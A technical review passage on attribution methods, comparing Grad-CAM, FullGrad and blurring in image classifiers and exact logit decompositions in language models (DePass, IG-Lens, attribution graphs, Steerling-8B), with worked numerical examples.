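Grad-CAM's results are hard for either side of the dispute to explain, since it doesn't combine layers and its map isn't complete. But it is closer to an exact decomposition than it looks. DenseNet201 and ResNet-50 average the last layer's activations over all positions before classifying the image. In such networks, Grad-CAM at that layer is the same as activation × gradient with the negative scores set to zero. Before that step, its scores add up to the logit minus the final classifier's bias. It differs from Integrated Gradients mainly in the layer at which it divides up the output.

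### Maps that look the same for every class

A map explaining why a network predicts "cat" should differ from one explaining why it predicts "dog". A reviewer of Srinivas and Fleuret's paper asked for evidence that FullGrad maps still differ between classes after the absolute-value step.

Suppose a photograph shows a cat on the left and a dog on the right, and a layer has two channels. For the "cat" logit, the channels contribute 4 and −1 on the left and −4 and 1 on the right. For the "dog" logit, every sign is reversed. Adding the channels on each side gives the map (3, −3) for "cat" and (−3, 3) for "dog". If a method takes absolute values before adding, both maps become (5, 5).

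Khakzar and colleagues measured this effect on VGG-16 by correlating each image's map for its most likely class with its map for its least likely class. They also ran the pointing game on photographs with several classes of object, and then ran a restricted version in which they used the top class's map to locate every object. If a method gives different maps for different classes, its accuracy should fall sharply in the restricted version.

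| Map | Correlation between classes | Pointing game | Restricted version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.03 | 74.1% | 48.9% |
| FullGrad | 0.48 | 58.4% | 50.5% |
| Grad-CAM with absolute values, last layer | 0.69 | 60.4% | 58.1% |
| Grad-CAM with absolute values, all layers | 0.92 | 58.1% | 56.2% |

Taking absolute values raised the correlation from 0.03 to 0.69 at the last layer alone. Combining layers raised it further to 0.92, because the maps from earlier layers were almost identical for every class. FullGrad maps also changed little when Khakzar and colleagues randomised the network's weights. These maps may show where the objects are without explaining the prediction.

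The objection is weaker against methods that keep the signs. Rebuffi and colleagues found that activation × gradient, which adds the channels with their signs, gave negatively correlated maps for the most and least likely classes. They also found that layers closer to the input are less class-specific, so even a signed combination could lose some of this contrast if it weights early layers too heavily.

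Grabska-Barwińska's test would have missed the problem. It compares a photograph's map with maps from other photographs, so a map that only outlines the main object would pass, whichever class it was supposed to explain.

In *When Can We Trust Deep Neural Networks?*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained networks to find defects in manufactured parts. In their examples, FullGrad gave nearly the same map for "defect" and "no defect", while the two Grad-CAM maps were complementary. They made use of this similarity by flagging suspicious images based on the overlap between FullGrad and Grad-CAM maps. On one dataset, this caught 10 of the 19 defects the network had missed, but it also flagged 64 sound parts.

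Dong and colleagues suggest that FullGrad's maps match across classes because early layers have not yet learned to tell the classes apart. In a network with two classes, taking absolute values could produce the same result. If one logit is the negative of the other, their gradients have opposite signs, so the FullGrad maps become identical once absolute values are taken, whatever the layers have learned.

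### Whether a hidden unit's position stands for its pixels

Enlarging a hidden layer to the size of the photograph assumes that each unit's score belongs to the pixels beneath it. The reviewer of Srinivas and Fleuret's paper raised this concern about location. Grabska-Barwińska's gazelle picture illustrates the risk, because the bias contributions of VGG-16's last convolutional layer are strongest around the edges, away from the animal.

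Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, built a test in which some scores are certainly wrong. They arranged four photographs in a square and gave each its own classifier, connected only to that photograph. When a method explains one classifier's output, any score it gives to the other three photographs is therefore an error. Input × Gradient and Integrated Gradients made almost no such errors, even when they were applied to hidden layers and the results were enlarged. The few errors occurred because enlarging the results blurred the boundaries between photographs.

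Grad-CAM did worse when two of the photographs showed the same class. It averages the gradient over all positions before multiplying by the activations, so it gave high scores to both photographs even though only one could affect the logit. Activation × gradient avoids this error by keeping a separate gradient for each position.

The test supports enlargement only at a coarse scale, because it can show that a score falls on the right photograph but not whether it falls on a bicycle's wheel or its frame.

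### Separating aggregation from smoothing and choice of layer

Comparisons between attribution methods often change the layer along with the method. Integrated Gradients usually explains the whole network, starting from the input pixels, while Grad-CAM explains only the part above the last convolutional layer, which is an easier task. Rao and colleagues therefore applied the methods at the same layers. They used a grid of four photographs of different classes, this time with ordinary connections, and measured how much of the positive attribution fell on the photograph of the class being explained. At the final layer, Input × Gradient and Integrated Gradients did about as well as Grad-CAM.

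They then tested smoothing without changing the layer. On VGG19, blurring the Integrated Gradients map at the input was enough to beat Grad-CAM at the final layer, without combining layers. Blurring also preserves the sum of the scores, apart from what spills over the edge of the image, so the improved map was still nearly complete.

*Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022), an earlier version of the study, suggests that blurring helps because it adds up the effects of all the pixels in a small area, which would capture groups of pixels as deeper units are supposed to. Blurring can also cancel positive and negative noise, but only if the map has kept both signs.

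The blur that beat Grad-CAM was 257 pixels wide, wider than each 224-pixel photograph in the grid. The test hardly penalises the resulting loss of detail because it measures only which photograph receives the attribution. The benefit of blurring also depended on the network. Blurring Input × Gradient helped on VGG19 but not on a version of VGG19 with batch normalisation, where much of the evidence is in the biases. On ResNet-18, which also has batch normalisation, blurring improved Integrated Gradients but not Input × Gradient.

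Grabska-Barwińska's VGG-16 experiment is still the best evidence that combining layers helps in itself, because it compared the combined map with single layers and allowed for the general effect of smooth maps. But it did not blur the single-layer maps. Blurring might have reduced their noise and improved them as much as combining layers did.

A better comparison would use three activation × gradient maps from one network: the map from the best single layer, a blurred copy of it, and an average of the maps from several layers. The researchers would choose the layer and the width of the blur on images not used in the comparison, and match the smoothness of the blurred map to that of the average. If the average still did better, smoothing and choice of layer could not explain its advantage. If the network had no biases and the maps kept their signs, all three would also have the same total,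 apart from losses at the edges.

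## Exact decompositions inside language models

Exact decompositions are easier to find in language models than in image classifiers because most language models are transformers, which build up their results by addition. A transformer keeps a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token of the text. Each layer contains attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens, and an MLP, a small network that processes one token at a time. The heads and the MLP add their outputs to the hidden state instead of replacing it. The final hidden state is therefore the sum of the token's initial values, called its embedding, and the outputs of all the heads and MLPs.

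### Splitting a logit by component

To compute logits, the model divides the final hidden state by its root mean square, a measure of its overall size, and takes a weighted sum for each possible next token. Only the division is nonlinear. The difference between two tokens' logits is

(w·e + Σᵢ w·aᵢ + Σₗ w·mₗ) / ρ,

where e is the embedding, aᵢ is the output of head i, mₗ is the output of the MLP in layer l, w is the difference between the two tokens' weights, and ρ is the root mean square. If ρ stays fixed at its actual value, each term is the direct contribution of one component, and the terms add up exactly.

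In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) used this identity to study how language models learn a task from examples in a prompt. Their prompts pair sentences with arbitrary labels, such as "foo" for pleasant events and "bar" for unpleasant ones, and end with an unlabeled sentence. They measured the margin, the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other label. A margin of 2 means the correct label is about seven times as likely as the other. In Qwen3-4B, a model with 36 layers, the sum of the contributions differed from the model's margin by only 0.045 on average.

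The identity does not give the effect of removing a component, partly because removal changes ρ. Suppose one head adds (6, 0) to a hidden state with two entries, and everything else adds (1, 1). The total is (7, 1), so ρ, its root mean square, is 5. If the logit difference is the first entry divided by ρ, the head contributes 6/5 = 1.2 and the rest contributes 1/5 = 0.2, for a total of 1.4. Without the head, the state is (1, 1), ρ is 1, and the logit difference is 1. Removing the head therefore lowers the logit difference by only 0.4, although the head's contribution was 1.2.

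The other reason is that later components use what earlier ones have added. Gao and Gao identified about ninety "reader" heads, which find the examples that match the new sentence and copy their labels. In Qwen3-4B the readers are in layers 21 to 29. Together, all the attention heads in those layers directly contributed only 0.14 to an average margin of 0.68, while the heads in the last six layers contributed 0.66. Yet when Gao and Gao replaced the outputs of twenty readers with their averages over many prompts, the margin fell by 0.74. Doing the same to twenty random heads changed it by 0.02.

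They then traced where the readers' influence goes. They changed the class of a sentence in the prompt and copied the twenty readers' outputs from that run into the original run, which lowered the margin by 1.08. When they also held the inputs of all heads and MLPs in the last six layers at their original values, the margin fell by only 0.39. Almost two-thirds of the readers' effect had passed through later components, and the direct decomposition attributes that share to those components. In Llama-3.2-3B, the same restriction did not reduce the readers' effect, so direct contributions may measure the readers' influence more accurately in that model.

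Gao and Gao also used direct contributions to predict the effect of an intervention. They expected disabling the seven late heads with the largest direct contributions to lower the margin by 0.3 to 0.5. The margin fell by 0.16, with a confidence interval that included zero, and they counted this as weak support.

They describe the exact decomposition as an accounting identity that does not test faithfulness. To test faithfulness, they kept the outputs of the heads they had identified and replaced those of all other heads at the final position. Keeping 79 heads preserved about 60% of the margin. This result depends on the replacement values, which play the same role as a baseline. When they used averages over ordinary text instead of similar prompts, the identified heads did no better than random ones.

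### A share for every input token

Direct contributions show which components contributed to the output, but not which prompt tokens those contributions came from. *DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) splits every hidden state into one share per input token and carries the shares through the whole network. Each token's embedding is initially assigned entirely to that token. The shares always add up to the hidden state, so multiplying each final share by an output token's weights gives scores that add up exactly to that token's logit.

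To keep the sum exact, DePass fixes three things at their values in the original run:

- The scale of each normalisation, so that every share is multiplied by the same factor.
- The attention scores, which determine how much each head copies from each token. With these fixed, a head's output is a weighted sum and divides cleanly among the shares.
- The activation of each unit in the MLPs. DePass divides the unit's output among the tokens, using a softmax over how strongly each token's share pushed the unit towards activating.

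Using the softmax is a choice, since other rules can also divide a unit's output into shares that sum to the exact total. Suppose a unit's activation is 2, with a push of 3 from one token and −1 from another. The softmax gives the tokens about 98% and 2% of the unit's output, while dividing it in proportion to their pushes would give 150% and −50%. The softmax also gives a positive share to a token with zero push.

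Hong and colleagues compared the softmax with a rule that subtracts the smallest push from every push and divides each result by the new sum. Both rules preserve the total because the shares they assign of each unit's output sum to one. On factual prompts such as "Audible.com is owned by", removing the 10% of tokens with the highest scores lowered the probability of the correct answer by 80.8% with the softmax and 64.8% with the alternative. Both decompositions are exact, so their totals cannot explain the difference.

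The way text is divided into tokens also affects the scores. In one prompt, the two halves of "Catalonia" score 6.16 and 1.27, or 7.43 together. When DePass treats the word as a single unit from the start, the word scores 6.38. The combined score of the other words rises by about the same amount, so the total stays at about 26.2.

Another example from Hong and colleagues shows that the scores depend heavily on which quantity is being explained. The table gives their scores for two possible continuations of "The capital of France is". The last column is the difference between the two sets of scores, which exactly decomposes the difference between the two logits.

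| Token | Score for "Paris" | Score for "known" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-of-text marker | −0.30 | 0.09 | −0.39 |
| The | 1.20 | 1.91 | −0.71 |
| capital | 8.94 | 6.00 | 2.94 |
| of | 1.02 | 1.41 | −0.39 |
| France | 5.06 | 1.80 | 3.26 |
| is | 1.20 | 1.41 | −0.21 |
| Sum | 17.12 | 12.62 | 4.50 |

For the "Paris" logit alone, "capital" scores far higher than "France". But "capital" also adds to the "known" logit, so "France" ranks first for the difference between the two logits.

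On Llama-2-13B, Hong and colleagues compared DePass with Input × Gradient, Integrated Gradients, a gradient-based version of SHAP and three methods based on attention scores. Removing the tokens that DePass ranked highest lowered the answer's probability the most. When they kept only the highest-ranked tokens, the methods did about equally well, with the attention-based ones slightly ahead.

They also used DePass to find the words responsible for a model's mistakes. They gave models false information along with a question, traced an internal signal of untruthfulness back to the prompt, and removed the tokens that contributed most to it. On one set of factual questions, the false information cut Llama-2-7B's accuracy from 57.5% to 10.2%, and removing those tokens raised it to 43.1%. Removing the same number of tokens chosen by an earlier method raised it to 25.7%. DePass beat that method in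 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset.

Fixing the attention scores omits part of a token's effect, because a token can also affect the output by determining which positions a head attends to. In Gao and Gao's experiments on Qwen3-4B, two heads carried 40% of the effect of replacing the final sentence with one of the other class. Holding later heads' attention queries (the part of the attention calculation that depends on the final position) at their original values removed 93% of these two heads' effect. A method that fixes the attention scores attributes none of this effect to the final sentence. It attributes it to the labels that the heads copied, even though the final sentence determined which labels they copied.

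### Splitting a probability across layers

The step from logits to probabilities is nonlinear, so contributions to a logit don't add up to a probability. *IG-Lens* (Nguyen, 2026) divides the probability itself among the layers. The method builds on the logit lens, which applies the model's final normalisation and output weights to an earlier hidden state, as if the network ended there. This gives a probability for the chosen token at every layer.

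IG-Lens applies Integrated Gradients along a path that starts at a baseline, the average hidden state over the text, and passes through the hidden state of each chosen layer in turn. Only the final normalisation, output weights and softmax lie between these states and the probability, so the integral over each segment is the difference between the probabilities at its ends. If the logit lens gives probabilities of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.6 at three successive layers, the second layer gets a score of 0.6 and the third gets −0.1. The scores sum to the final probability minus the baseline probability. Nguyen's default version computes these differences directly, without gradients.

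Nguyen tested this on Llama-3.2-1B answering "The capital of Vietnam is Hanoi". For the word "capital", the hidden state after layer 12 accounted for 0.96 of the probability. For "anoi", the second part of "Hanoi", 0.59 came from the last layer. But layer 12 was the first layer chosen, so its score includes the effects of all earlier layers. Choosing different layers would change the scores but not their sum.

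The drawback of this exactness is that a layer gets no credit for information that only later layers can turn into an answer. Gao and Gao's readers show that this can be a large part of a component's effect. Nguyen accepts this limitation and writes that a method can't both measure total effects through the full network and have scores that sum to the change in probability. This is generally true of methods that remove one layer at a time, but Shapley values calculated over layers instead of inputs could do both with much more computation.

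Nguyen also proposes a causal test. If IG-Lens traces a token's origin to a certain layer, disabling that layer should lower the token's probability more than disabling other layers. The paper reports no results for this test, so the evidence so far shows only that the arithmetic is correct.

### Attribution between hidden layers

Researchers looking for circuits often want to know how strongly a feature in one layer affects a feature in the next. Integrated Gradients can measure this when applied to the earlier layer's hidden state instead of the input. One argument for using it is that hidden states, unlike pixels, have no natural set of axes, and whichever axes the researcher chooses, the method's straight path from the baseline ensures that it gives no credit to directions in which the hidden state does not differ from the baseline.

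Researchers disagree about whether such scores should be complete. Critics can object that completeness makes the scores depend on how the network behaves near the baseline, which may have little to do with the present input. They can also object that perhaps no sensible method can satisfy completeness. Defenders can reply that scores need some normalisation, because without a limit on their total it is unclear what they are shares of. But scores that aren't meant as shares can have a clear scale without a fixed total. For example, the effect of removing a feature is measured in units of output.

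Completeness is also hard to maintain over several layers. The average hidden state over a dataset is a natural baseline, but applying a layer to its average input may not give its average output. If a ReLU's input is −1 for half the data and 1 for the other half, its average input is 0, which it maps to 0, but its average output is 0.5. Scores measured from the average in one layer therefore may not add up to the change from the average in the next.

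Individual scores can differ depending on how a layer is divided, even when the total is exact at every boundary. *LIG* (Suzuki, Hino and Murata, 2026) applies Integrated Gradients separately to the attention and MLP parts of each layer in BERT, an older language model, and multiplies the normalised scores. The resulting scores sum to 1, as do those from treating the whole layer as one step, but the two sets of scores match only approximately.

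Averaging over a dataset raises another problem. Suppose feature A scores 3 on one input and −3 on another, while feature B scores −1 and 7, so the totals are 2 and 4. The plain averages are 0 for A and 3 for B. They add up to the average total of 3, but they make A look irrelevant. The root mean square, which squares the scores before averaging and then takes the square root, gives 3 for A and 5 for B. It reflects A's effect on both inputs, but the scores now sum to 8 instead of 3. Someone who wants to know which connections are strong has good reason to prefer the root mean square, even though it isn't complete.

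### Error terms

An exact decomposition of a model into human-readable features usually needs a term for whatever the features miss. Anthropic's attribution graphs, introduced in 2025, show how features influence each other and the output on a single prompt. They include error nodes for the parts of the computation that the features fail to reproduce. A completeness score measures the proportion of influence that comes from features and input tokens rather than error nodes, with more weight on the parts of the graph that affect the output most.

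*Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen et al., 2026) uses an error term in a simpler setting. It approximates each token's output weights as a combination of features shared with other tokens. For the prompt "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a", a small Qwen model's logit for "bug" exceeds its logit for "insect" by 20.37. The features, led by several related to software defects, contribute 20.43, leaving an error term of −0.06.

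The sum would be exact however poor the features were, because the error term is defined as whatever remains, so the size of the error is more informative than the total. Across 8,009 logit differences from six models, the features alone missed the true value by a median of 10.1% and favoured the correct token 92.6% of the time. He and colleagues also tried replacing all of a model's output weights with the approximations. In one of Google's Gemma models, this preserved the top-ranked token in only 33% of cases, even though the features captured most of the variance in the weights.

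### Models built to be additive

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a model trained from the start to use human-readable concepts. Just before the output, the model splits its hidden state into three parts: a weighted sum of directions for more than 33,000 labelled concepts, a similar sum for three times as many unlabelled concepts, and a residual. The output step is linear, so every logit is exactly the sum of the contributions from these three parts.

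This design also has an error term, the residual, which is the hidden state minus the other two parts. The split would therefore be exact even with random concepts. Suppose a logit of 10 divides into 7 from labelled concepts, 2 from unlabelled ones and 1 from the residual. An untrained version might divide it into 0.5, −3 and 12.5, which also add up to 10. The two differ in the concepts' share of the total absolute contribution, which is 90% in the first case and 22% in the second.

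Training is designed to raise this share, for example by randomly switching off the residual so that the model learns not to rely on it. In Steerling-8B, the concepts' share reached about 88%, including concepts that nobody has named. Removing the residual would have raised the share to 100%, but Madsen and colleagues kept it because the model performed noticeably worse without it.

In addition to an exact sum, their definition of faithfulness requires the scores to predict, within a stated tolerance, how the output changes when someone intervenes on the model. Complete and linear scores can fail to do this, according to the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues. The interventions must also resemble situations the model encountered in training.

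Steerling-8B is trained to fill in masked tokens, so its training inputs already include a way to represent a missing word. Madsen and colleagues use the mask token as the baseline for Integrated Gradients. The baseline then occurs in ordinary training, but the points on the path between it and the actual word do not, because they are blends of the two.

A concept's contribution can be exact even if its label is misleading. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender. Its contribution to the logit would be exact, and changing the concept would have the predicted effect, but a reader would misunderstand what information the model had used.

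An early test showed the difference between an exact decomposition and control over the model. Madsen and colleagues tried to steer a checkpoint from late in Steerling-8B's initial training towards 72 random concepts by adding each concept's direction to the hidden states in earlier layers. A language model then scored the text from 0 to 2 for how strongly it expressed the concept and for its quality.

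| Method | Concept expressed | Text quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Describing the concept in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Adding the concept's direction | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |

Adding the direction expressed the concept most strongly but damaged the text, so describing the concept in the prompt gave the best overall result. About a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers added their directions. The exact sum applies only to the final linear step, and the added directions first had to pass through nonlinear layers. Madsen and colleagues traced the problem to training, which had not included such additions, and added steering examples to the next stage.
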